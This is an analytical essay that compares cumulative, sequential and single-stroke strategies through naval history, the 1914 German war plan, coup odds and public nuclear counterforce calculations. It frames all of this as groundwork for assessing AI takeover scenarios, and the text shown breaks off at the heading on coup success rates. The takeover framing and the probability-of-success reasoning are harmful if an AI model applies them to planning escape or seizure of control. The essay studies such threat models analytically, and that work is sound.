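# Cumulative and single-stroke strategies under uncertainty, and what AI takeover scenarios assume

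## Cumulative, sequential and single-stroke strategies, and how to tell them apart

Strategic theory sorts plans partly by how their actions depend on one another. In a sequential strategy, each step depends on the one before it, as when an army must take one river crossing before it can try for the next. A cumulative strategy consists of many small, independent actions whose total effect decides the outcome. The standard example is a campaign against merchant shipping. A single-stroke strategy stakes the outcome on one short, concentrated action, such as a coup or a strike meant to disarm an opponent. The first two terms come from the American naval officer J.C. Wylie, who wrote about them after the Second World War. He did not have a separate category for single-stroke strategies.

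Cumulative, sequential and single-stroke plans fail in different ways, so anyone estimating a plan's chance of success first needs to know which kind it is. Most of the evidence comes from the long records of coups, surprise attacks, blockades and insurgencies. In some AI takeover scenarios, a system seizes control in one move, and in others, people gradually lose their influence to AI over years. Neither has happened, so judging these scenarios relies heavily on comparison with older kinds of plan.

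### Wylie's two wars in the Pacific

Wylie fought at Guadalcanal, joined the staff of the US Naval War College in 1950 and later retired as a rear admiral. In April 1952 he published "Reflections on the War in the Pacific". According to an essay by the strategy scholar Frank Jones for the US Army War College (Jones, 2025), the article discussed four strategic decisions of that war, the last being how the United States used force against Japan. Wylie argued that the United States had fought in two quite different ways at once.

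One way was the advance across the islands. General Douglas MacArthur's forces moved up through the Southwest Pacific while Admiral Chester Nimitz's crossed the Central Pacific, and each landing captured an airfield or anchorage for a later one. Wylie described these as discrete steps, each "growing naturally out of, and dependent upon, the one which preceded it". The other way was the submarine campaign against Japanese merchant ships. A submarine could sink a tanker in one strait whether or not another had sunk a freighter elsewhere, and a patrol that sank nothing did not set back the next. By the end of the war, submarines had sunk more than half of Japan's merchant tonnage and brought its economy close to collapse.

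Wylie expanded the idea in his 1967 book, *Military Strategy*, where he wrote that each action in a cumulative strategy is "no more than a single statistic, an isolated plus or minus". James Holmes's *Cumulative Warfare* (2015) says that one can draw a sequential campaign on a map as lines leading to an objective, while a cumulative one looks like paint splattered on the paper. *Joint Action*, an essay from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), quotes a longer passage from Wylie's book. According to that passage, if one step of a sequence had gone differently, the rest of the sequence would have been different too. In a cumulative strategy, small items pile up until they become critical, at a point nobody knows beforehand. That point is the threshold, the accumulated total at which the opponent can no longer resist or recover.

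*A Collective Failure of Grand Strategy* (Milevski, 2011) credits the naval writer Herbert Rosinski with introducing the contrast between sequential and cumulative strategies, and Wylie with building a theory of strategy around it. Wylie's purpose was partly to get soldiers and sailors talking. He thought that officers who had not examined their own theory could not properly appreciate anyone else's. Defense.info's *Rear Admiral Wylie, Jr.’s Approach to Strategy* quotes him on this.

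Wylie also thought that the two kinds of strategy belonged together. Heather Venable's review of *Military Strategy* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* reports his view that cumulative effort does not decide a war by itself but can settle whether the sequential effort succeeds, so the strategist must find the effective balance that uses the fewest resources. Wylie said he knew of no major case in which a cumulative strategy had won alone. Holmes suggests this is because the loss of one merchant ship shocks nobody, and a government can absorb a very large number of such losses without ever reaching a point at which it feels beaten.

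Wylie's own account of Japan is in slight tension with this. In a lecture that September, *Maritime Strategy*, Wylie (1952) named economic suffocation as the main instrument that made Japan give in. The two claims are compatible, since the suffocation depended on a control of the sea that fleets and landings had helped to win. But someone who credits the blockade with the victory and treats the landings as support will call the war cumulative, and someone who does the reverse will call it sequential. The lecture offers a better description of how the two kinds of strategy relate: sea power usually works by slow stifling with a few critical thrusts, and the thrusts, which get all the attention, would not be critical without the "tedious and constant tightening of the screws".

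### Where the single stroke fits

A coup does not fit neatly into either of Wylie's categories. It is not at all cumulative. Its structure looks sequential, because its steps form a chain, meaning that all of them must succeed for the plan to succeed. Some units must join the conspirators and move at the right time, the conspirators must capture the head of government, and the rest of the army must conclude that the outcome is settled.

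Sequential and single-stroke strategies differ in the time available between steps. Months passed between the larger Pacific landings, so commanders could replace losses, wait for ships or pick another island. They went around Rabaul, Japan's main base in the Southwest Pacific, instead of storming it. This fits Wylie's definition, since a changed step gives the sequence a different pattern but need not end it. Conspirators who find at four in the morning that a regiment has stayed in barracks have no such time to adjust. A single-stroke strategy is usually a series of steps that must be completed within hours, which leaves few chances to repair a failure. The speed also leaves the opponent few chances to respond, which is why people attempt such strategies.

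The word "usually" is needed because an assassination by one gunman may involve very few steps, and some strikes have enough redundancy to succeed even if several parts fail. Not every sudden blow is a single-stroke strategy, either. Wylie's 1952 article treated Pearl Harbor separately, as a decision about how to start a war, and cited the naval historian Julian Corbett on how commonly maritime wars had opened with a secret strike before any declaration. As Jones relates, Japan's larger plan was to seize the resources of Southeast Asia and the Indonesian islands and then hold them in a war of limited scope. The attack on the American fleet was short and concentrated, but Japan did not expect it to win the war by itself. It was the first move in a plan that still needed everything afterward to go right. Whether a surprise attack is a single-stroke strategy depends on what its planners were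 relying on to happen next.

### Delbrück's pair and Milevski's reading

The German military historian Hans Delbrück, who died in 1929, drew an older and different distinction, between strategies of annihilation and strategies of exhaustion. As Petersen (2012) summarises it in *Clearing the Air*, annihilation relies on the decisive battle alone, while exhaustion uses both battle and movement. A commander following a strategy of exhaustion conserves his forces and fights when the moment suits, so as to wear the enemy down.

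Delbrück's annihilation often coincides with Wylie's sequential strategy, and his exhaustion with Wylie's cumulative strategy, but the two distinctions answer different questions. Delbrück asked how the enemy comes to give up, while Wylie asked whether one action depends on another. A commander can exhaust an enemy through a series of marches and sieges that each depend on the last, which is exhaustion in Delbrück's sense but not cumulative in Wylie's. Wylie's distinction is more useful for estimating odds, because whether actions depend on each other determines how a failure affects the rest of the plan. Delbrück's is useful for identifying where a planner expects the outcome to be decided.

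Petersen adjusts the scheme so that both strategies aim at the opponent's will instead of his army. Exhaustion then means wearing down that will through blockade, through the social effects of casualties, or by denying the opponent his aims for longer than he can tolerate. Annihilation means inflicting as much destruction as possible in a short time and a small space. This makes a threshold hard to locate, because ten thousand casualties may break one state's will and barely affect another's. Petersen also doubts that anyone practises either strategy in pure form. In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, Prussia and its German allies came about as close to annihilation as campaigns get when they crushed the French field armies, but they still had to besiege Paris.

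Lukas Milevski, a scholar of strategy, gives Wylie's distinction a different foundation. He starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that force can take, protect and hurt. In a later article, which CIMSEC quotes, he proposes that sequential strategy uses force to take and protect, while cumulative strategy uses it to inflict damage. From this he derives both the strength and the weakness of cumulative strategy. Guerrillas who avoid battle can deny their enemy control of the war for years, but they cannot take anything decisive. He writes that they can never render the enemy helpless and can only bring him to recognise that he cannot force a result, after which the side with more willpower and domestic support prevails.

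This explains Wylie's finding that accumulation does not win alone better than Wylie did. If a cumulative strategy can only hurt, the party being hurt always makes the last decision. But small separate actions can also take things. A fait accompli is a small gain taken at once, which the opponent must accept or fight to reverse. A state that collects such gains in unconnected places is accumulating by Wylie's test and taking by Milevski's. CIMSEC's essay extends this reading, classing conventional land power as sequential, and guerrilla warfare and sea, air, space and cyber power as cumulative. That seems too neat, because land armies on the Western Front spent much of the First World War wearing each other out. Milevski's account fits the many cumulative strategies that work by damage, but it should not serve as the definition of cumulative strategy.

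### Chaos, and why an average can outlast a path

Whether a plan is sequential or cumulative also affects how far ahead anyone can predict its course. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until nobody can predict the system's detailed future, though its averages may stay predictable. *Pinball Chaos* (2013) traces the idea of chaos to the mathematician Henri Poincaré in the early twentieth century and uses the pinball machine as a model of it.

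*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how fast small differences in a ball's path grow in a simplified pinball machine, as part of an argument about the limits of artificial intelligence. Three round disks of radius R stand in a triangle, with a gap of at least L between any two. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces perfectly. Two balls start on parallel tracks a tiny distance d apart and strike the first disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, the directions its surface faces at those points differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so the balls' paths diverge by at least 2d/R. When the balls reach the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart.

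So every bounce multiplies the error by 2L/R or more. Heninger takes R as 2 centimetres and L as 5, which gives a factor of five. Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², about 244 million. If the two balls started one atom's width apart, they are now 2.4 centimetres apart, which is more than the radius of a disk, so one could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it. Better equipment helps little, because each fivefold gain in precision extends the forecast by only one bounce. A launcher a thousand times more accurate would add about four. Quantum mechanics also prevents anyone from positioning the ball with much better than atomic precision. The calculation ignores any error in the ball's initial velocity, so it overstates how many bounces can be predicted.

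Yet one can often predict the statistics of such a motion, as AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's essay, points out. Suppose that someone launches ten thousand balls, each with its own invisible error. Where any one ball ends up depends on its error. But the bounces scatter the balls over all the routes that the board allows, so the share that leaves on the left depends on where the disks stand, which anyone can measure with a ruler. If each ball has an even chance of going left, independently of the others, the number that do so will nearly always be within a hundred or so of five thousand, because the random differences mostly cancel out.

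That example assumes that the balls are independent of each other and that the disks stay where they are. In a conflict, the second assumption is the doubtful one, because an opponent who notices steady losses can move the disks. For example, a navy that starts to sail its merchant ships in escorted convoys changes the odds for every submarine at once, and past data on lone freighters would not have predicted the new average.

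The limit of twelve bounces also applies only to a player who launches the ball and then watches. Heninger observes that good players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the board. Someone who can act again after every step needs to predict only one step ahead. This is a large part of the practical difference between a campaign with pauses and a coup. Milevski defines control as being certain of the outcome without being certain of how it will be reached. A good pinball player has that sort of control, at least for a while, and so did the American commanders in the Pacific by 1944.

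### Five tests

The answers to five questions largely show whether a plan is cumulative, sequential or single-stroke. The table gives the typical answers for each kind.

| Question | Cumulative | Sequential | Single-stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each step need the last? | No | Yes | Usually yes, within hours |
| What does one failure cost? | One small gain | Delay or a change of route | Often the whole plan |
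| Are gains kept? | Only if they outpace repair | Yes, while someone can defend them | There is little to keep until the end |
| Is there a moment after which the opponent's response no longer matters? | Perhaps, at a threshold nobody can see beforehand | Late, as positions build up | Yes, and the plan aims straight at it |
| How much hangs on particular people, times and places? | Little | A fair amount | Nearly everything |

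An analyst can answer the first question by imagining one action in the middle removed and checking what happens to the next. Actions that rely on the same weapon, cipher or paymaster are less independent than they look. American submarine patrols were separate from each other, but for at least the first year and a half of the war they shared a badly flawed torpedo, which made patrol after patrol less effective.

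The consequences of failure need the same scrutiny. A blockade that misses one ship loses only that ship, but one failed action in a secret effort may expose all the others. Such a plan carries a discovery risk, which is the chance, per action or per unit of time, that the opponent discovers the effort and stops it. The gains from a thousand small thefts are cumulative, but if one arrest leads to all the thieves, a single failure ends the whole plan, as it would in a sequential strategy.

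Whether gains last depends on how quickly the enemy can replace its losses. The submarine campaign worked because it sank ships faster than Japanese yards could replace them. Holmes makes the same point about the air campaign against the Islamic State, which commentators in 2015 were trying to measure by the number of militants killed. If the group was recruiting fighters faster than it lost them, it was growing even if the number killed was high. A forecast that adds up successes without subtracting repairs is therefore unreliable.

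The fourth question is whether a plan targets an opponent's capacity to resist or his will to resist. Leaders whose country has run out of fuel cannot sail their fleet, whatever they decide, but they can keep fighting a war that their country is merely tired of. If a plan depends on persuading the opponent to give up, his response matters until the end, and the plan probably has no point of no return.

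The pinball table shows why it matters whether a plan depends on particular people, times and places. A plan that needs one official to be in one building on one night depends on one particular course of events, while a plan that needs a certain share of a year's shipping to pass within reach of a submarine depends on an average. Either plan can fail, but research and experience improve the second plan's odds much more than the first's.

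When the answers conflict, the first two should count most, because they determine whether an estimate should treat the actions as conditions that must all hold or as contributions to a total.

### Britain after Trafalgar

Wylie's lecture of September 1952 describes a good case for trying out the tests. In October 1805 the Royal Navy won the battle of Trafalgar, and France never again seriously disputed Britain's control of the sea. But Napoleon controlled much of the continent, Britain had no army that could beat his, and the war lasted ten more years. Wylie concedes that the details of those years look confused, with disconnected battles across Europe, rival trade decrees, subsidies to nearly every government that would fight, changing alliances and bribery. He finds three constants, however. Britain kept up economic pressure all round the edge of Napoleon's empire. It landed armies wherever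 he was exposed, and when he turned on them in strength, it took what it had gained and withdrew. It also never committed to a single military plan for winning the war.

On the first two tests, this is a cumulative strategy. An expedition to Portugal did not depend on one to the Low Countries, and failures stayed small by the standards of the war. The Walcheren expedition of 1809 is the hard case, since fever on the Dutch coast killed thousands of British soldiers and the force achieved little. But it did not affect Britain's position at sea or Wellington's army in Portugal. The result on the third test is mixed. Britain kept command of the sea throughout, but its coalitions on land collapsed repeatedly, and each time it had to pay for a new one. There was also no visible moment of decision, since Napoleon abdicated in 1814 but came back the next year and had to be beaten again.

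The last test shows where the cumulative label starts to fit less well. Wylie credits Admiral Sir James Saumarez, who commanded in the Baltic, with holding secret meetings aboard his flagship that gave the Tsar the freedom to turn against Napoleon. Wylie says the French disaster in Russia in 1812 could never have happened without this use of sea power. That is a strong claim, and Wylie was a naval officer recommending maritime strategy to other naval officers. Napoleon chose to invade Russia, and distance, hunger and the Russian army destroyed his forces. It is easier to believe that a decade of pressure made Napoleon likely to overreach somewhere, and that Britain was in a position to benefit wherever he did. On this reading, the strategy relied on the average effect of the pressure and didn't depend on a particular place or date.

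Britain's cumulative efforts from 1805 to 1815 were also part of a larger sequence. Wylie insists that control of the sea must come first and exploitation second, so Britain had to gain that control before those efforts could begin. If the navy had later lost command of the sea, most of the expeditions and much of the economic pressure would have ended too.

### Germany in 1914

Germany's plan for war against France comes close to the opposite extreme. The general staff expected to fight France and Russia together and thought Russia would mobilise slowly. It therefore planned to send seven of its eight field armies west, with the strongest wing swinging through Belgium, destroy the French army in about six weeks, and then move the troops east by rail. Historians disagree about how closely the plan followed a 1905 memorandum by Alfred von Schlieffen, the previous chief of staff, but they largely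 agree that Germany needed a quick victory in the west.

In Germany's 1914 war plan, nearly every step depended on the one before it. The right wing could not cross Belgium without the roads and railways at the fortress city of Liège, could not outflank the French without crossing Belgium on schedule, and could not go east until it had beaten France. Particular times, places and people mattered a great deal. The last forts at Liège held out until 16 August. Russia invaded East Prussia in the middle of the month, sooner than the German staff had expected, and the chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, sent two corps east while the campaign in France was still undecided. In early September a gap opened between the two armies on the German right near the river Marne. Moltke sent a lieutenant colonel, Richard Hentsch, by car to the army headquarters, and on 9 September, partly on Hentsch's word,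 the right wing began to retreat.

In ambition this was nearly a single-stroke strategy, and Delbrück's word "annihilation" fits it well. Germany was counting on one short campaign and had no good plan for what to do if it failed. But the campaign ran over weeks, so commanders could and did improvise, for better and worse. The second test distinguishes it most clearly from a coup. Failed conspirators seldom keep anything, but when the plan failed, Germany lost its chance of a short war and still had its army, most of Belgium and a wide strip of northern France. It held that territory for four years.

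After that, the war was largely cumulative. The British blockade cut German imports, and both sides wore down each other's armies in the trenches. Germany had staked the war on a timetable, but in 1917 it turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to sink British shipping tonnage faster than the Allies could replace it.

### Plans with more than one kind in them

Nearly all the cases above mix these strategies, in a few patterns. Sometimes accumulation prepares a decisive move, as in Wylie's image of the screws and the thrust. Sometimes a quick move comes first and a long struggle to hold the gains follows, which is roughly what Japan intended in 1941. The two can also happen at the same time and support each other. Island landings gave American submarines and bombers closer bases. By sinking ships, the submarines and bombers left the garrisons on the next islands short of food, fuel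 and ammunition.

A strategy of one kind can also contain strategies of another. Each submarine patrol was a small chain, in which the boat had to reach its area, find a ship, get into position and hit it with a torpedo that worked. Most patrols could fail at some step without much harm to the campaign, because there were hundreds of others. The night of a coup is also a chain, but the months before it may consist of many separate approaches to officers, and no single refusal matters much unless the officer who refuses also reveals the plot. It therefore helps to apply the tests to each layer of a plan separately, and then to ask which layer the outcome depends on. The submarine campaign depended on the total losses it inflicted, while a coup still depends on the night itself, however patiently the plotters have recruited.

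## Estimating the odds of a single stroke

Suppose a plan has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The whole plan then succeeds with probability pⁿ. Ten steps at 0.9 give a 35% chance of success, even though each looks fairly safe by itself. Ten steps at 0.99 give 90%. A 95% chance over ten steps requires about 0.995 at each, or one failure in two hundred attempts, and few planners have attempted any step that many times.

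If the steps have different chances of success, their probabilities still multiply, so the whole plan can't be more likely to succeed than its weakest step. A plan with nine near-certain steps and one that has a 50% chance will succeed at most half the time, and more work on the nine can barely improve the odds.

### Remedies for a weak chain

Backup methods can make a plan with many steps much more likely to succeed. If each step can be completed in three independent ways, and each way works 70% of the time, all three fail together with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. Each step then succeeds with probability 97.3%, and ten such steps succeed with probability 76%, compared with under 3% if each step had only one way to succeed. This gain depends on the methods being independent. If one broken code or one arrested courier can block all three, the probability of completing the step falls back towards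 70%.

Correcting course has a similar effect but takes time, which the planners of a coup seldom have. If a planner can notice each failed step and repeat it once at the same odds, each step's chance of success rises from 90% to 99%, and the ten-step plan's rises from 35% to 90%.

A planner can also wait until some of the conditions visibly hold. If six of the ten steps come before the commitment, the chance of success at the moment of acting is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The first six steps are still as hard, but a plotter who sees one of them fail can call off the attempt and perhaps try again later. Each month of delay adds to the risk of discovery. Waiting also affects any comparison with history, because most of the attempts historians can count were made when the planners thought the moment was right.

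### The odds for one warhead and for two hundred

The most complete published calculations of this kind concern a disarming nuclear first strike, which aims to destroy an opposing state's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. Strategists call attacks on such weapons "counterforce". The calculations start with one warhead and one missile silo.

Analysts describe accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP, which is the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads land. They combine the warhead's yield and the silo's hardness into a lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. The lethal radius grows with the cube root of the yield and shrinks as the silo gets stronger. If the missile works, the chance that its warhead destroys the silo is

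1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

When a warhead's lethal radius equals its circular error probable (CEP), it has a 50% chance of destroying its target. Halving the CEP raises the chance to 94%, whereas achieving the same gain through higher yield would take a weapon eight times as powerful. The analyst then multiplies by reliability, so if 85% of missiles work, 94% becomes 80%.

Improved accuracy changed the debate. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that one American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If misses are independent, a 98% chance of destroying one silo would have required 42 of the 1985 warheads, whereas two of the 2017 warheads give a 99% chance.

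But a disarming strike has to destroy every silo. If each silo has a 98% chance of being destroyed, a strike on 200 silos leaves four intact on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.98²⁰⁰, or under 2%.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average survivors out of 200 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | Practically zero |
| 98% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

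These figures assume that failures are independent, but some of the most important ones would not be. Suppose the attacker doesn't know how strong the silos are. Each strike succeeds 99.9% of the time if they are weak and 96.1% if they are strong, with even odds between the two. The average is still 98%, with four expected survivors, yet the chance of destroying all 200 rises to about 41%, because the attacker usually destroys them all if the silos are weak and almost never does if they are strong. The "under 2%" figure therefore applies only when misses are independent. Shared uncertainty can make complete success much more likely, but the attacker cannot know beforehand which case applies.

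The definition of success matters at least as much. If each target has a 98% chance of being destroyed and failures are independent, the chance that ten or fewer of the 200 missiles survive is over 99%. An attacker who could tolerate ten surviving missiles would therefore be very likely to succeed, but one who had to destroy them all would have only about a 2% chance.

### The 2006 model and the replies to it

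In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), Lieber and Press applied standard unclassified formulas to a hypothetical American surprise attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces. They concluded that the attack would have a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The title of a fuller version, *The End of MAD?* (2006), refers to "mutual assured destruction", the Cold War condition in which neither side could strike first without suffering ruinous retaliation. Lieber and Press thought the United States was close to escaping that condition.

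They allowed for imperfect weapons and reported that the strike would still destroy the whole Russian arsenal if American weapons were 20% less accurate than they had supposed, or only 70% reliable, or if the silos were 50% harder. They also wrote that this did not guarantee success in reality. The model assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 targets, an average of 3.6 each. If 30% of warheads failed independently, all four aimed at one silo would fail 0.8% of the time, and one or two of 200 silos would survive for that reason alone. Complete success at 70% reliability therefore requires more than the average number of warheads on each silo, or replacements for missiles that visibly fail.

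James Wirtz, a scholar at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued in an exchange of letters that assumptions the tests had not varied determined the result (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007, *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*). Lieber and Press had assumed that Russia's submarines were in port and its mobile missiles in their garrisons, that the United States could ready its whole force unnoticed, and that Russia could not launch before the first warheads arrived. They had carefully estimated the probability of the last step in the chain but treated the earlier steps as certain.

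Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, criticized those earlier steps in detail. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (Podvig 2006) cited some evidence that up to a quarter of Russia's mobile missiles might be in the field in normal times. Podvig conceded that the real share might be lower, but he did not accept that it was zero. Lieber and Press replied under his post that, according to a few experts they had interviewed, there were periods when apparently no mobile missiles were in the field. This disagreement matters more than any dispute about accuracy, because one dispersed regiment has nine missiles, and if the attacker can't find them, it hardly matters whether the silos' odds of destruction are 98% or 99.9%.

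In *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, the arms-control analysts Blair and Chen (2006) partly agreed with the model about warning time. They accepted that accurate submarine missiles could probably reach Russian silos before Russia could launch. But they put the margin at between a few seconds and a few minutes, and thought that no cautious planner on either side could say which would happen first. They also reported that throughout the Cold War the Pentagon required its forces to be able to destroy 70 to 90% of Soviet targets, and that its planners generally considered a complete disarming strike unrealistic. Even so, the 1991 war plan aimed 69 warheads at a single radar site near Moscow.

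Much of the remaining dispute was about how many surviving enemy weapons an attacker would accept. Tom Sauer, writing alongside Wirtz, held that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough to deter. Lieber and Press answered that leaders had risked more than a city in 1914 and 1941, and that American leaders in the 1950s kept a first-strike plan though they were never certain of escaping retaliation. This is a fair point about leaders, and it means an attempt is more likely than Sauer allowed, though no more likely to succeed.

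Lieber and Press agreed with Podvig that a surprise strike in peacetime was implausible and that a Russian alert would reduce the danger to Russia's forces. They had already written in *The End of MAD?* that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably fail. This is a large concession because, as Wirtz had noticed, the conditions for a strike tend not to occur together. In calm times the target is exposed but nobody has a reason to attack, while in a crisis somebody may have a reason but both sides disperse their forces. An analyst who estimated the odds of "a reason to attack" and "an exposed target" separately and multiplied them would overestimate the chance of having both at once.

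In *Launch Under Attack*, published in War on the Rocks, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT simulated a Russian strike on America's 400 missile silos 10,000 times per scenario. They assumed that no Russian missile failed and that no explosion disrupted other incoming warheads. One warhead per silo left about 205 missiles intact. An attack with all of Russia's deployed ballistic missiles would have left only about 40 if every extra warhead had been as effective as the first, but it left about 102, probably because a larger attack has to use less accurate missiles.

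The dispute has continued, though the number of targets has changed greatly. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) called Russia the hardest case for their claim and said that what they had learned since 2006 mostly strengthened it. They acknowledged that many countries could make their forces much more survivable, given time and motivation. The MIT researchers Carr and MacDonald criticized Lieber and Press's 2017 work. They accepted that the technologies were improving but wanted much stronger evidence that a new era had begun.

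In 2006 Lieber and Press credited China with 18 intercontinental missiles, each carrying one warhead. By 2023, according to their *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, China was expanding from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700. Albertson, Amato and colleagues describe new Chinese silos as part of that expansion. If a strike has a 99% chance of destroying each silo it targets, it destroys all of them 83% of the time when there are 18 and 5% of the time when there are 300. Russia has 4,600 nuclear weapons, 2,600 of them strategic, according to an American figure in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026).

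American strategy still includes counterforce, but to limit damage, a more modest aim than disarming an opponent. CGSR's *2025 Net Assessment Workshop Summary* (2026), from a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, adds that the United States had not yet adapted its posture to the Russian and Chinese changes. In *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, Leitenberg (2026) surveys more than 40 models of American–Soviet exchanges and discusses factors that simple kill calculations omit, including systematic aiming error and the chance that the victim launches while under attack.

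The newest argument, made by Pimpale (2026) in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike feasible. Much of the case in his longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, depends on finding submarines and mobile launchers. That is at least the right step to worry about, since the older calculations are weakest for hidden weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, accept that AI may improve targeting, but answer that nobody can test a real first strike on the actual target, which makes confidence in one nearly impossible. Better sensors would raise the odds of success at several steps, but the attacker would still not know whether those odds were high enough.

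### Steps that planning cannot secure

The nineteenth-century Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for whatever makes real war differ from war on paper. Everything in war is simple, he wrote, but the simplest thing is difficult, and the difficulties accumulate. Most of his examples are small, such as fog that hides the enemy, a report that fails to reach the commander, or rain that keeps a battalion on the road for eight hours instead of three. He also noted that a battalion is made up of individuals, and that the least important of them can cause a delay.

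So far this is only pⁿ with a very large n. The historian Alan Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, also reads friction and chance as signs that war is nonlinear. In a linear system, effects are proportional to their causes, and one can study the parts separately and add up the results. Neither is true of war, because each side reacts to the other and a small event can have enormous consequences. In a passage reprinted by the blog Isegoria (2014), Beyerchen quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell on unstable systems. Heninger's pinball is an example of such a system.

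When someone estimates the odds of a single stroke, reliability means different things at different steps. Engineers can test a missile fifty times, find the faulty valve and replace it, and a planner can add a second missile in case the first still fails. But suppose a step requires the officers on duty in another country to hesitate for four minutes longer than usual. Nobody can rehearse that with those officers, whose decision may depend on who is ill that night or how someone words a telephone call. More planning does little for such a step, and a more detailed timetable may make the plan more likely to fail by adding moments at which events have to match it. The planner's best hope is to depend less on the step, by leaving slack around it or finding a way to do without it.

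Rehearsal does not eliminate surprises, even inside one's own organisation. Montoya and Kemp relate that on 10 January 1984 a computer fault sent an American missile crew a message that their nuclear missile was preparing to launch itself, and security forces parked a truck on top of the silo in response.

Opponents can deliberately add to friction. The American fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd complained in the notes he made in his copy of Clausewitz that the author never thought of magnifying friction for the enemy (Garard 2023, *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*). Technology has not clearly reduced friction either. Watts, in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, treats it as an inevitable obstacle to effective action, contrary to hopes that technical advances would shrink it. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024) argues that new sensors, networks and autonomous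 systems reduce some kinds of friction, amplify others and perhaps create new ones.

### When multiplying misleads

Multiplying guessed probabilities can make a long plan look much less likely to succeed than it is. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee, and put his chances at 2%, which is about the chance of surviving six stages at even odds. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and reasoning, used the forecast as his example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy.

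One success does not refute a 2% forecast, since events given that probability should happen one time in fifty. Yudkowsky's complaint was that people list stages, give each a middling probability and multiply, without asking how likely a later stage is once the earlier ones have gone well. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid figures like 97%, so anyone who wants a low answer can get one by listing more stages. The wiki entry *Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives a case where confidence was reasonable. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which implies roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did.

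The probability that A, B and C all happen is always the probability of A, times that of B given A, times that of C given both. This reduces to pⁿ when each of n steps has the same probability p of success, regardless of how earlier steps went. In a coup, however, a planner can infer a great deal about later steps from earlier successes. Suppose that ten army units must join, and that the plotters think the army is equally likely to be sympathetic or hostile. Each unit joins with probability 0.95 if the army is sympathetic and 0.45 if it is hostile. Each unit then has a 70% chance of joining overall, so pⁿ gives 0.7¹⁰, or just under 3%. The true probability that all ten join is about 30%, because a sympathetic army supplies all ten about 60% of the time and a hostile one almost never does.

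Correlation makes a chain of steps more likely to succeed, but it makes backups less useful because they can fail together. The same shared mood that brings ten units over together would also close three supposedly separate routes at once. Montoya and Kemp recount that in 1979 a training tape left in the American warning system simulated all the data needed to confirm a Soviet attack, so checks meant to be independent failed at the same time. An analyst therefore has to look for common causes both among the steps and among the alternatives at each step.

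The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky met the same puzzle outside war when they studied a federal development programme in Oakland, California, that had struggled to get anything built. Contemporary Thinkers' page on their book *Implementation* describes their calculation of how sharply a programme's chances fall as it needs more approvals. A programme that needs seventy approvals has a 49% chance of getting them all if each is 99% likely, and less than a 3% chance if each is 95% likely. Yet many federal programmes do operate. Officials who are refused come back with a smaller request or bundle several approvals into one negotiation, and early agreements put pressure on those who have not yet agreed. These are the same remedies for a weak chain as before, and conspirators can use fewer of them than an organisation with time and a legal mandate, which can use nearly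 all.

Yudkowsky also singled out an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman accepted that people can misuse staged estimates but defended using them with care. He seems right, because a list of steps gives critics specific claims to dispute, which a single intuitive number does not. One precaution is to split a step in two and see whether the total changes. A person who gives 0.9 to a step should give about 0.95 to each half. Someone who still gives 0.9 to each half is letting the length of the list affect the estimate.

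The opposite error is to leave steps out. A plan with ten listed steps, each with a 0.99 chance of success, appears to have a 90% chance overall, but five unlisted steps at 0.9 each would reduce that to 53%. Planners are prone to this error because they list their own actions, while much of what can go wrong depends on what other people do. Lieber and Press's model, for example, covered warheads rigorously but relied on generous assumptions about Russian inaction. A sensible estimate therefore allows for failures that nobody has thought of. The best guide to the size of that allowance is the base rate, the share of comparable past attempts that succeeded, because those attempts also faced the unlisted steps.

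## What coups and surprise attacks show

About half of all recorded coup attempts succeed. That is a surprisingly high rate for plans with many steps and little time to fix any that go wrong. The rate partly reflects how scholars count coups and when plotters choose to act.

### How often coups succeed

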